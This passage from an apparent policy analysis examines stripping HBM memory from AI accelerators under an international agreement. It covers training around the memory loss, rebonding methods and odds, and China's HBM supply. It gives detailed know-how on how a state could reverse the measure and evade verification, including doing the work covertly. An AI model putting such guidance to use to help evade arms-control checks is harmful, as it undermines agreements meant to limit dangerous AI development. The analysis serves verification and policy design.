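Losing memory capacity would hamper someone training on a single server. Eight one-stack H100s have 128 GB in total, enough for the training state of about 10 billion parameters. But developers of large models already divide the training state among many chips. A model with a trillion parameters needs 12 TB, which is the combined memory of 150 intact H100s or 750 one-stack chips. A country with 10,000 one-stack chips would have 160 TB. Dividing the model among more chips requires more communication and lowers efficiency, but it doesn't prevent training.

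### Training from host memory

The other way around the capacity limit is to keep the training state in host memory. MegaTrain, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, does this for models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single GPU. It handles each training step as follows:

1. The GPU loads the weights of one layer from host memory, runs the training text through that layer and discards the weights. The next layer's weights arrive in the meantime.
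2. It keeps the activations of only some layers, as checkpoints.
3. It then goes through the model in reverse, one block of layers at a time. It reloads the weights, recalculates the missing activations from the nearest checkpoint and works out the gradients.
4. It sends the gradients back to host memory, where the CPU updates the weights.

*Horizon-LM* (2026) describes a similar design and estimates that running the optimizer on the CPU saves about 12 bytes of GPU memory per parameter.

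A slow link is tolerable because the traffic depends on the size of the model, not on the amount of text in each step. In MegaTrain, each 2-byte weight crosses to the GPU three times per step, making 6 bytes. For each token of text, the GPU performs about 8 operations per parameter, including the recalculation. With N tokens in a step, the intensity is

8N ÷ 6 operations per byte moved over the link.

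Full speed over PCIe needs 15,450 operations per byte, or about 11,600 tokens per step. MegaTrain processed about 160,000 tokens per step in one GH200 test, well above that minimum. Speed also depends on overlapping loading with computing, and it fell by 31% when Yuan and colleagues turned the overlap off.

The table shows their results for a model with 14 billion parameters. Its 168 GB training state was too large to fit in the memory of any of these GPUs.

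| GPU | GPU memory | Link to host memory, each way | Speed reached | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 16 GB/s | 30 TFLOP/s | 21% |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 32 GB/s | 57 TFLOP/s | 37% |
| A100 | 80 GB | 32 GB/s | 122 TFLOP/s | 39% |
| GH200 | 96 GB | 450 GB/s | 264 TFLOP/s | 27% |

The RTX 3090, a graphics card for video games, is the closest match for a chip with one stack. It processed up to three sequences of 8,192 tokens at a time. An H100 with 16 GB might be limited to one or two. Two would be enough to hide the PCIe traffic, but with only one, the traffic would reduce speed by up to 30%. Training on longer texts would be harder because their activations take up more memory.

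These results do not show that a state could train a frontier model this way. Each test used a single GPU, and Yuan and colleagues leave multiple GPUs to future work. In a server with eight chips, the chips would compete for host memory with each other and with the CPU as it updated the weights. The owner of a large cluster would probably do better to keep the training state in the remaining HBM, spread across the chips.

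The results apply only to partial removal. MegaTrain used 74 GB of HBM in the GH200 test, mostly as working space for activations. On a fully stripped chip, the activations would also have to cross the link, and the matrix products would slow to the speeds estimated earlier. 10,000 fully stripped H100s on PCIe would do about as much matrix arithmetic as 90 intact ones with current software, and might match 360 with the improved method of sharing inputs between compute units.

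### Chips designed without HBM

Some companies build AI chips without HBM and keep the model in SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that other processors use for caches. By the companies' own figures, Groq's first chip has 230 MB of SRAM and about 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while Cerebras's WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, has 44 GB and 21,000 TB/s. Both companies are known for very fast decoding, but Groq needs hundreds of its chips to hold one large model. Cerebras also uses its processors for training. It stores the weights in a separate memory unit and streams them to the processor one layer at a time, much as MegaTrain does.

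A stripped H100 could only imitate this design poorly. Its compute units have about 33 MB of memory in total, a seventh of what Groq's chip has, and the L2 cache may not help because it does not store data from host memory. Holding the 14 GB model on-chip would take more than 400 stripped H100s, which would have to pass results to one another for every token. Each chip would read its share of the weights very quickly, so the group might still decode at a good speed for a few users.

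Fast decoding is still possible after full removal, but it takes hundreds of stripped chips to do the work of one intact chip, which makes this approach unattractive. A state with 10,000 stripped H100s could run about 24 copies of a small model, the same number that 24 intact H100s could run. A single copy of a trillion-parameter model, at 8 bits per parameter, would need about 30,000 stripped chips.

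### Which use suffers more

Some proposals for agreements would let states run AI models but stop them from training new ones. Partial removal suits that purpose poorly because it slows running models more than training them. With one stack left, decoding slows to a fifth of its former speed, while large matrix products might keep more than half of theirs. An owner who can no longer serve users economically might still be able to train.

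The capacity limit, by contrast, restricts training more than inference, since training state takes six times as much space as the weights alone. For someone with a few chips, this could matter more than bandwidth. It probably would not for a country with thousands, which could spread the model over more chips. The capacity limit also restricts inference by leaving less room for KV caches, so it does not affect training alone.

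Unlike partial removal, full removal would slow training more than single-user decoding with current software. Matrix products over PCIe would slow by a factor of about 110, and decoding by a factor of 52. Sharing inputs between compute units would reduce the first factor to about 28, so decoding would again slow more. In both cases, neither training nor decoding would be worth the electricity for most owners.

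Modern training methods also make the two uses more alike. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Much of the work is therefore decoding. Patel and colleagues call reinforcement learning the main driver of AI progress and write that a huge part of it is inference. If decoding took 80% of the time in such a run, and partial removal made decoding five times slower while leaving the rest unchanged, the run would take 4.2 times as long.

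The owner could avoid much of that delay by using intact chips within the agreement's cap to produce the answers and stripped chips to calculate the updates to the weights. Partial removal would then slow reinforcement learning only to the extent that the owner had too few intact chips. It would slow pretraining even less, because pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of existing text, involves no decoding.

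## Bonding memory back on

A stripped chip stays slow only until its owner attaches working HBM, a step called rebonding. A plant could clean the empty site and solder a new stack onto the old package, or it could remove the logic die from the old package and build a new one around it. The second method is closer to ordinary packaging work, though it sounds more drastic.

### Published cases

Nobody appears to have documented replacing an HBM stack on a finished commercial accelerator, but one company advertises the service. Ensei, a Hong Kong firm with a workshop in Japan, offers on its website, *Datacenter GPU Repair*, to replace individual stacks on H100s and H200s. It quotes $2,000 to $8,000 per repair, with memory work near the top of that range, and gives a 90-day warranty.

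The page gives no test results and describes no completed repair. It also calls the work "BGA rework", which usually means replacing parts that sit on an array of solder balls on a circuit board. Replacing an HBM stack is a different job because the stack sits on microbumps surrounded by cured epoxy. The wording may just be loose, but the page gives too little evidence to rely on its claim.

Other repair shops seem to do only board-level repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* relays a Reuters report on about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen, one of which repairs up to 500 GPUs a month. The firms replace fans and diagnose memory and board faults, and Tom's Hardware thinks they can probably resolder whole GPU packages. It lists a delaminated interposer among the faults that nobody can repair. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*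 (2025) describes Chinese repairers who salvage chips from dead boards and modify them by hand. Neither account mentions fitting a new HBM stack.

HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centers, so a repair shop that could replace a stack would have plenty of customers. The lack of reports of such repairs is therefore some evidence that they are impractical with a repair shop's tools. It is much weaker evidence that a packaging plant couldn't do them, because a plant has better equipment and little reason to repair old chips while it can sell new ones.

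### Cleaning the site and restoring the pads

A technician would first check whether the site is usable. A microscope shows torn pads, a height map shows which pads stand too high or too low, and an electrical test finds short circuits.

The technician next has to clear the old epoxy, which plasma can reach from above once the stack is gone. If an inspector milled only partway into the base die, the technician also has to remove the rest of that die without damaging the pads beneath it.

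Removing the old solder is more delicate. Each pad has a thin layer of metal that solder can stick to, and the solder and this layer form a brittle alloy, called an intermetallic, where they meet. An engineer at PacTech, which sells solder repair machines, describes how to remove solder without harming the metal layer (Chip Scale Review, 2021). Milling tools scrape off the intermetallic and some of the pad metal. The next joint then uses up more of the metal, and if too little remains, the joint can come loose.

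PacTech's machine lowers a hot ceramic tube into the solder to melt it, then sucks the solder away, leaving about 5 µm on the pad. In a separate trial, solder bumps went through 40 laser reflows without losing strength. If the same were true of HBM, the pads could tolerate several attempts to attach memory.

An HBM joint is harder to clean than the article's ordinary solder bumps. It is only about 25 µm across and has a thin cap of solder, so a 5 µm residue is a large part of the joint. Heat also makes the copper–tin intermetallics grow, and after years in a data center they may have replaced most of the solder. They melt above 400 °C, so a vacuum tool that works at soldering temperature would leave them behind, and the technician would have to solder onto them or trim them level.

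If the pads are too worn to reuse, a plant could in principle rebuild them. *Flip Chip Packaging Rework* (Arvin, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2021), an IBM patent, describes the process. Liquid etchants strip the solder, the intermetallic and the pad metals one layer at a time, each with little effect on the layer below. The plant then deposits a thin seed layer, uses a light-sensitive coating to mark out the pads, and plates new metal. The patent covers wafers, loose dies and substrates, but gives no yields.

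Making new pads on an HBM site would be very difficult. The site is a pit about 0.7 mm deep, with the logic die on one side and resin on the others, so the coating would not spread evenly, and the etchants could attack nearby joints. Attaching memory to the old package therefore depends on the original pads being reusable.

### Finding a compatible stack

The replacement has to match the memory circuits on the logic die, which nobody can change. For example, an HBM4 stack will not work on a B200 because it has twice as many data lines as the B200's HBM3E. Some processors do work with neighboring generations of memory. The H100's processor works with HBM2E or HBM3, and the H200 pairs the same processor design with HBM3E.

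Stacks from different makers should be interchangeable within a generation, but the new stack also has to fit the space the old one left. An HBM3 base die from SK Hynix measures 10.8 by 9.8 mm, and the gap between neighboring chips can be as small as 60 µm, so the new stack might not fit if it is slightly wider or if a ridge of resin remains.

The stack's height matters because the cooler presses on both the memory and the processor. Patel and colleagues write that a stack has to be as tall as the logic die beside it. A stack built to HBM4's height limit, 55 µm above the old one, would hold the cooler off an older processor. A stack that is too short is less of a problem, because thermal material can fill the gap. Makers fit both 8 and 12 layers of DRAM into the same height by thinning the dies, so a stack with a different capacity could still be the right height.

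The firmware may be more restrictive than the hardware. It may contain memory timings only for stacks that NVIDIA has approved, and the owner cannot add others. The safest replacement is therefore the same model from the same maker, and any other stack would need to be tested.

A salvaged stack is a poor choice even if it is the right model. Workshops reportedly crack or warp many of them, and the bumps need the same cleaning as the pads on the package. In *Rework*, the chipmaker Microchip advises customers against reusing some of its smallest chips after removing them from a circuit board, except for failure analysis, and HBM is more fragile than those chips.

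### Custom base dies

From HBM4 onward, some accelerators may work only with memory stacks made for them. Ahmad and colleagues describe a design from the chip company Marvell that keeps the usual DRAM dies but replaces the base die. Standard HBM4E moves data over 2,048 lines at 16 gigabits per second each. Marvell's version reaches the same 4.1 TB/s with 1,024 lines at 32 gigabits per second each. It also moves the memory controller from the processor into the base die.

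Chip designers have a good reason to do this, because it frees space on the processor. Marvell says its design frees about 60% of the processor area used for memory circuits. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that those circuits take up about 16% of NVIDIA's Rubin, so a similar saving there would free about a tenth of the chip for other uses. This is probably why NVIDIA chose custom HBM for its future Feynman chips.

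A processor built this way has no standard memory interface, so an ordinary HBM4 stack would not work with it. The owner of a stripped chip would need a stack with the matching base die, and the company that controls the base die's design could decide who gets one. Several memory makers might still supply the DRAM on top. A state that made its own DRAM would have to copy the base die too, which means working out an unpublished interface and manufacturing the die on an advanced logic process. This design would make memory removal much harder to reverse, but it does not apply to the H100 or the B200, which use standard HBM.

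### Aligning and soldering on a bent package

The bonding machine uses cameras to line up the stack with its pads. Patel and colleagues report that machines for assembling HBM stacks, whose internal connections are about 40 µm apart, need to be accurate to a few micrometers or better. Rotation also matters, because turning an 11 mm stack by a tenth of a degree moves its corners by about 13 µm, half the width of a bump.

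Solder microbumps can absorb modest misalignment, bending and differences in expansion, according to an article by the packaging company ASE in Chip Scale Review (2026). Molten solder also tends to pull a part into alignment. Hybrid bonding lacks this tolerance, so the industry's decision to keep microbumps for HBM4 makes rebonding easier.

The plant can melt the solder by reflow or thermocompression bonding. Reflow would also melt the joints under the logic die and the other stacks. Thermocompression bonding suits a single replacement better because most of the package stays cooler. It has been in use for over a decade, and Chip Scale Review (2023) lists next-generation HBM among its latest applications. However, it heats the new DRAM as well as the joints, and the force can damage bumps.

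Manufacturers originally bond the memory to a thick, flat silicon wafer, but in a finished package the thinned interposer bends with the substrate below it. If the 153 µm bow that Yip and colleagues measured on an 85 mm package at 250 °C follows a smooth curve, the bow across an 11 mm memory site is a negligible 1 to 3 µm. However, a site 20 mm from the center also slopes, with one edge 20 to 40 µm higher than the other. If the machine pressed a level stack onto that slope, it would crush the bumps on one side, and those on the other side might not touch their pads.

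*A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, gives an idea of how much unevenness solder tolerates. The team built HBM stacks at SK Hynix by melting the joints between eight memory chips and a base die. All the joints formed reliably as long as each chip's warpage at 220 °C stayed within ±20 µm. Beyond that, some of the solder didn't reach its pad. The team raised the limit to ±30 µm by mixing chips from different parts of the wafer, so that their curves partly canceled out.

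A bonding head that tilts to match the site could solve most of the problem, or a fixture could hold the package flat. Ahmad and colleagues describe a package from Lightmatter that warped by 59 µm at 260 °C. Lightmatter held it down with a magnetic fixture while attaching the interposer to the substrate, and more than 95% of the assemblies worked electrically. But the bumps in that step were about three times as far apart as those under HBM, and all the parts were new.

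Flattening an old package is riskier because years of service may already have left small cracks in the underfill between the interposer and the substrate. Clamping the package flat while it is hot puts more stress on that layer. *Module Stress Correlation for 2.5D TSV-based Heterogeneous Package* (2025), a study from Amkor, identifies cracks in this underfill as a common failure that can go on to break the solder bumps there.

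### Underfill, testing and calibration

Once the solder has set, the new stack needs underfill. If the plant uses ordinary epoxy, a faulty stack becomes as hard to remove as the original. The two-stage underfill that Gaynes and colleagues propose would avoid this. It can't make the original stack easier to remove, but a plant could use it for every stack it adds and test each one before the final cure.

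The resin also has to fill the whole gap. In one molding setup, Lee and colleagues at SK Hynix found air pockets 200 µm wide near the centers of most chips. A pocket that size would leave about ten joints unsupported at the 55 µm HBM spacing. The team eliminated the pockets by changing the mold pressure, the vacuum and the resin dispensing pattern. A plant rebonding memory would have to make similar adjustments for its own resin, and in a narrower space, because the logic die blocks access from one side.

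The plant first runs a low-speed electrical test for open joints and short circuits. The processor then has to calibrate the link by adjusting the timing of the data lines until it reads the stack correctly. An HBM3E line running at 9.2 gigabits per second sends a new bit every 109 picoseconds, and the signal is readable for only part of that time. In Intel's simulation of a faster HBM4E link, which Ahmad and colleagues report, the signal was readable for 67% of each bit's duration, or about 56 picoseconds. A misshapen joint or a damaged wire shortens the readable time. Slowing the memory lengthens it, so a chip with mediocre joints might still work at reduced bandwidth if the firmware allows it.

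If some connections still fail, lane repair moves their signals to the spare bumps. proteanTecs' *2.5D Packages* (2020), a webinar from a company that makes chip-monitoring technology, describes a system for HBM2E that monitors connections for signs of weakness after the chip enters service and switches to spares the next time the chip starts. This would be useful for rebonded memory, whose joints might pass their first test and then deteriorate. It can't help if a power connection has failed over a wide area, or if the processor's firmware lacks this monitoring.

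### Moving the logic die to a new interposer

The alternative is to give up on the old package and save only the logic die. Nobody has published an account of doing this with an AI accelerator, but a plausible sequence would be:

1. Grind away the substrate and the interposer from below, stopping just before the logic die. This avoids having to pull the die off its underfill.
2. Remove the remaining resin with plasma, then etch off the old solder and pad metal.
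3. Set the loose dies in resin to form a new wafer, so that ordinary machines can handle them. Arvin and colleagues describe this step for single dies.
4. Add insulation and plate new bumps, with extra wiring if the bumps need to move.
5. Test each die and discard the bad ones.
6. Place the good dies and new HBM on a new interposer, then finish the package as in normal production.

The main advantage is that the memory goes onto a flat, clean surface. The plant can also test a die before using scarce HBM on it. According to Arvin and colleagues, the extra wiring can adapt a die to another manufacturer's parts that have a different joint layout. It cannot change the memory circuits inside the die, so the limits on HBM generation still apply.

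This approach requires much more work on the logic die itself. A die of 26 by 33 mm, about the largest that a lithography machine can print, has room for about 280,000 bumps at a 55 µm spacing, although designers may not fill every position. An HBM3 stack has at most 8,000. The first step also risks damaging the die, because the grinder has to stop within a few tens of micrometers of its fragile low-k layers.

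The plant would need a new interposer that matches the die exactly. NVIDIA and TSMC have the design, but the chip's owner does not. A laboratory could take apart a few samples and trace the wiring, which is feasible for a silicon interposer because it contains no transistors. It would need to do this only once per model. The B200 would be harder than the H100 because it has two processor dies, and both would have to survive and then communicate at full speed over new bridges.

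| | New stack on the old package | Logic die on a new interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Bumps or pads to restore | Up to 8,000 per stack, on the interposer | All the bumps on the logic die |
| Condition of the old interposer | Must be intact | Does not matter |
| Surface for the new memory | A pit in a bent package | A flat wafer |
| Main danger to the logic die | Heat and force from the site beside it | Cracks while grinding and cleaning |
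| Equipment | Plasma, solder removal, a precise bonder and special fixtures | A full packaging line, plus grinding, etching and plating for used dies |
| Design work | Fixtures and trial runs | A copy of the interposer and the substrate |

The repackaging of older chips is a partial precedent. Spory's *Increased High-Temperature Reliability and Package Hardening of Commercial Integrated Circuits* explains how Global Circuit Innovations, a company in Colorado, takes dies out of plastic packages, coats their pads with nickel and gold, and mounts them in ceramic packages that tolerate more heat. The US military uses this service to replace obsolete chips. Global Circuit Innovations' *Integrated Circuit (IC) Die Extraction Reassembly Automation* describes a 2019 Air Force project to automate the process.

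This shows that a die can still work after it is removed from its package, and that the process can make economic sense when no new chips are available. But the dies in such packages are typically small and connect through fine wires to large pads around the edge. Far fewer connections have to survive than on an accelerator, and a technician can make each new one separately.

For a few chips with clean memory sites, reusing the old package is probably better, since it needs no new interposer. A state with a working packaging line and thousands of identical chips would probably do better to move the dies to new interposers. Development would cost a lot at the start, but most of the later work would resemble normal production, and damage to the old memory sites would not matter.

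### The odds of restoring all the memory

Small failure rates add up when a chip needs several stacks. Suppose a plant attaches each stack successfully with probability p, and the result for one stack does not affect the others. It then succeeds with all n stacks with probability pⁿ. If a share s of the logic dies survived the removal of the old memory, the share of stripped chips that regain all their memory is

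s × pⁿ.

An H100 needs five stacks, so if each stack is bonded successfully 95% of the time, the plant can restore 77% of the chips that survived removal. A B200 needs eight, and at a 90% success rate per stack, the plant can restore 43%. If only 80% of the chips survived removal, the plant restores 62% of the original H100s and 34% of the original B200s.

| Success rate per stack | 1 stack | 5 stacks | 8 stacks |
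|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% |

Nobody has measured p for HBM on a used package, and 95% would be hard to reach. Without spares, a 95% chance that all 1,696 signal bumps of an original HBM stack work requires a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 per joint. Spares allow a much higher failure rate if the failures are scattered, but not if they cluster in a torn or sloping part of the site. Success rates above 95%, like those Adeia reports for reworked hybrid bonds and Lightmatter reports for its package, come from fresh parts in controlled trials.

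The odds improve if the owner needs fewer stacks. With p at 90% and s at 80%, a plant could return one working stack to 72% of stripped chips, compared with 34% for all eight. Even one stack makes an H100 useful. The plant could also try all eight sites on a B200 and accept any chip with at least six working stacks. About 96% of the surviving chips would pass, or 77% of all stripped chips. This works only if the processor can run with memory missing from arbitrary sites, which current firmware probably does not allow. Firmware that requires a full set of stacks is a significant obstacle to rebonding.

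A second attempt also improves the odds if the plant tests each stack before the final cure and can replace a failed one without harming the site. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, allowing two gives a 99% chance per stack and a 92% chance that all eight succeed. Each retry uses up some pad metal and perhaps another stack, and it reheats the neighboring memory.

The assumption that stacks fail independently is also approximate. A badly bent package might lose several stacks at once, while a flat one loses none. For the same average p, this clustering leaves more chips with a full set of memory than the formula predicts.

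At current prices, failures would make rebonding expensive. HBM3E reportedly sells for $4,000 a stack in Shenzhen, so five stacks cost $20,000. If 77% of attempts succeed and each failure wastes all five stacks, the memory alone costs about $26,000 per restored H100. Ensei puts the price of a replacement H100 or H200 at $25,000 to more than $40,000, so a company that can buy new chips has little reason to rebond old ones. A state that could not legally obtain new chips under an agreement might be willing to pay much more.

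## Which states have the equipment and the memory

A state would need packaging plants and a supply of working HBM to rebond memory onto thousands of stripped chips. Few states have either. Those that do would usually run out of memory first, because a plant can keep bonding for years but every restored H100 uses up five stacks. China is the hardest case to judge because its plants already attach millions of stacks a year, but it makes very little HBM of its own.

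### Packaging plants

Taiwan has the most capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and TSMC packages most of them, with help from companies such as ASE and SPIL. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators are about six days of normal production. Samsung in South Korea and the American companies Amkor and Intel can also join HBM to logic dies, as their test packages show, although Amkor's main plants are in Asia.

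China's plants are less advanced, but they work at a scale that matters here. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C, which has eight memory stacks. If the rest were 910Bs, which have four, Huawei's suppliers would have attached about 5.8 million stacks that year. Most of this memory reached China as loose stacks, so Chinese plants presumably attached it.

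It is less clear which plants have the equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese foundry XMC aims to produce HBM memory* names JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor (SJSemi) as companies with HBM packaging technology. Tongfu runs a joint venture with AMD and reportedly supplies Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* reports that in early 2025 Tongfu was sending customers samples of HBM2 stacks it had assembled from other companies' dies. Tom's Hardware could not determine whether Tongfu also mounts stacks beside processors. JCET showed a package design for HBM3E at a 2026 trade fair, but Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that JCET cannot manufacture the design itself and would have to outsource production.

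Nobody has published measured yields for these plants. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, and AI Frontiers assumes 70% for Chinese AI chips. If every failure in an eight-stack package came from a badly attached stack, an 80% yield would mean that about 97% of stacks were attached successfully. That rate is for new parts on a flat interposer, so rebonding would presumably succeed less often.

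Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the bonding machines. Zakaria (2025) writes in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* that the controls do not restrict bonding equipment for HBM. Patel and colleagues write that the controls restrict the most advanced machines, such as the thermocompression bonders that the Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3, but that older machines can do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. Both accounts concern machines that build stacks, but mounting a stack on an interposer is similar work. If either account is right, a shortage of bonders would not stop China from rebonding.

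The controls matter more for a plant that moves logic dies to new interposers, because silicon interposers need through-silicon vias, and Epoch AI lists the machines that fill these vias with metal as controlled. It lists grinders, aligners and inspection tools as mostly uncontrolled. But China already makes packages with silicon interposers for Huawei, and Zakaria expects Chinese toolmakers to meet the country's needs for vias.

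### Memory outside China

SK Hynix took 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). An order for 500,000 stacks would be small for any of these companies. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA uses 52% of the world's HBM. If each of NVIDIA's 5.9 million chips has eight stacks, NVIDIA uses about 47 million stacks a year and the world produces roughly 90 million. Half a million stacks is then about two days of world production.

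But buyers are competing for nearly all of that output. Epoch AI reports that even NVIDIA, the largest customer, is considering as little as 192 GB of memory for Rubin Ultra, down from the 1 TB it had planned. A state with its own HBM maker could get stacks for rebonding, but only by taking them from new accelerators.

### What remains of China's stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US export controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues write that 11.4 million of these came directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement.

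Most of these stacks are now inside finished chips. Epoch AI gives enough detail to follow the count:

1. Huawei received about 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. By the end of 2025, it had made 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. With a fifth of packages failing, these used up 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million.
3. Smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips, which saved about 1.5 million stacks from the stockpile. Huawei therefore started 2026 with about 4.3 million.
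4. That is enough for 430,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch expects Huawei to build them all in 2026.

If Huawei used the memory at a steady rate, about 300,000 stacks remained in early December 2026. This number is very uncertain because it depends on an assumed packaging yield and on a smuggling estimate that Epoch calls highly speculative. It also leaves out the 2.6 million stacks that went to other Chinese companies, and nobody seems to have tracked how those were used. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, which was probably too early.

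The remaining stacks would also fit few stripped chips. Most are 16 GB HBM2E stacks, but most H100s use HBM3, which arranges its channels differently. HBM2E stacks would probably not work on an interposer wired for HBM3. They would suit the H100 version that NVIDIA sells with HBM2E, or the 80 GB A100, the H100's predecessor. They might also work with an H100 logic die on a new interposer, if the firmware accepted them.

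### Whether China makes its own HBM

Recent reports about ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, seem to conflict. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, November 25, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (EconoTimes, December 7, 2026) reported that CXMT was making limited amounts of HBM3E.

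The December article names no source and gives the same yields that Reuters had reported six weeks earlier. The original reporting comes from The Information and Reuters. On August 31, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun producing HBM3E in small quantities. On October 28, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter, who said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of them said it expected to start limited production within two months.

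These accounts are compatible. CXMT has been making HBM3E in small amounts since the summer, mostly for customers to test, and may have moved to limited commercial production by December, well short of volume production. According to Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*, CXMT plans to expand output in 2027, and customers could put the memory in products that year if their tests go well.

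Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, according to Reuters, so CXMT has to start roughly three times as many stacks as SK Hynix for each good one. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. This would be a drawback in a new chip but hardly matters for an H100, which was designed for HBM3.

The forecasts for 2026 vary widely, and all came out before the October report on yields. The table compares them with the 500,000 stacks needed to restore 100,000 H100s.

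| Supply in China, 2026 | Stacks | Share needed for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's stockpile at the start of the year (Epoch AI) | 4.3 million | 12% |
| CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker (Epoch AI) | about 1.5 million | a third |
| CXMT (Patel and colleagues) | 2 million | a quarter |
| All Chinese makers (AI Frontiers) | 7 million | 7% |
| Smuggled stacks (Epoch AI) | about 0.5 million | all of it |

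Epoch derives two of its figures from its chip counts. It estimates that Chinese memory will supply 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each. Adding packaging losses and the share that goes to other companies brings the total to about 1.5 million stacks. Epoch uses the same method to estimate the number of smuggled stacks.

AI Frontiers gives a figure of 7 million "dies", but its estimate of 600,000 finished chips works only if each "die" is a whole stack. Seven million single dies would make fewer than a million stacks.

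Chinese production is probably at or below the low end of this range. A survey in late November found no volume production, which would be unlikely if CXMT had made 2 million good stacks. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) also reports that Huawei has asked buyers of the Ascend 960DT to find their own memory, which is another sign of a shortage. However, Huawei already ships what it calls its own HBM and, as Downing notes, has not named the maker.

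### How long the shortage might last

China's HBM shortage should ease over the next few years. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM will rise from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Better yields would increase output further. An agreement that relied on China's lack of memory would therefore weaken within two or three years, unless it also limited HBM production.

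The shortage will last longer for newer types of HBM. Zakaria expects CXMT to make HBM4 with an older type of base die, though it would lose some speed. HBM4E and later types will be difficult for China because they need more advanced lithography for the DRAM and a more advanced logic process for the base die. China might therefore come to find it fairly easy to supply memory for an H100 or a B200 but still struggle to supply it for a Rubin, which needs HBM4.

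Some of China's new HBM output may not fit NVIDIA's chips. According to Peddie, Huawei researchers will describe a custom HBM in February 2027 with a 4,096-bit interface, twice as wide as HBM4's and four times as wide as the HBM3 interface in an H100. Such a stack could not connect to an NVIDIA processor. If Chinese memory makers turned to custom designs like this, a state that wanted to restore stripped chips would have to keep a separate production line for standard stacks.

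### Restoring 100,000 accelerators

To restore 100,000 H100s with all their HBM removed, China would need 500,000 good stacks, five per chip, if every stack bonded successfully. If one in ten failed and could be replaced, it would need about 556,000. If failed stacks could not be replaced, 500,000 would restore only about 59,000 chips, because all five stacks on a chip would have to bond on the first attempt. At the reported Shenzhen price of $4,000 a stack, 500,000 stacks would cost $2 billion.

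In late 2026, China could find that much memory only by taking it from Huawei and other chip designers. On Epoch's figures, that amount is about four months of Chinese HBM production, and probably more given how little CXMT seems to be making. The most convenient source would be the accelerators' original stacks, if the inspectors had removed them intact and left them in the country.

Bonding would take much less time than finding the memory. At the rate implied by Huawei's 2025 production, Chinese plants attach 500,000 stacks in about a month. Rework is slower, but even if each bond took ten minutes, 50 machines running around the clock would finish in ten weeks.

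Preparing the old sites might take longer than bonding. If removing the leftover resin and solder took one machine-hour per site, 100 machines would need seven months. The bonding and cleaning times are both guesses, but cleaning is the less familiar job. Packaging plants already own bonders, but few would have a hundred machines for cleaning used HBM sites.

Once it had worked out the process, a state with a secret stock of memory could restore a large fleet of accelerators within about a year of deciding to do so. It could develop the process earlier on a few spare chips, and this work would be hard to detect from outside.

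### Old dies or new ones

A state with 500,000 stacks could use them to build new accelerators instead of putting them on stripped chips. This would avoid all the difficulties of rebonding. The better choice depends on how many new logic dies the state can get and how good they are.

China has more logic dies than it has memory to pair with them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to finish. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. So H100s stripped of their memory would not relieve a shortage of processors in China.

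They would still be better processors. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT at about half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. Since the 950DT has four stacks and the H100 has five, each stack supports more computation on an H100. The comparison of the options in the table leaves out differences between generations of memory and assumes each stack is fast enough for whichever chip it goes into.

| Use of 500,000 stacks | Working chips | Computing speed, in H100s | Total memory bandwidth |
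|---|---|---|---|
| Old H100 dies, no failures | 100,000 | 100,000 | 335,000 TB/s |
| Old H100 dies, 90% success per stack | 59,000 | 59,000 | 198,000 TB/s |
| New Ascend 950DTs, 80% of packages work | 100,000 | 51,000 | 400,000 TB/s |
| New Ascend 910Cs, 80% of packages work | 50,000 | 39,000 | 160,000 TB/s |

The old H100s would provide more arithmetic throughput than the new 950DTs if the plant can restore more than about 51% of them, which requires a success rate of 87% per stack. The 950DTs would provide more memory bandwidth even if every H100 worked. A state that mainly wanted to run models for many users would probably choose the new chips, and one that wanted to train models might prefer the old ones.

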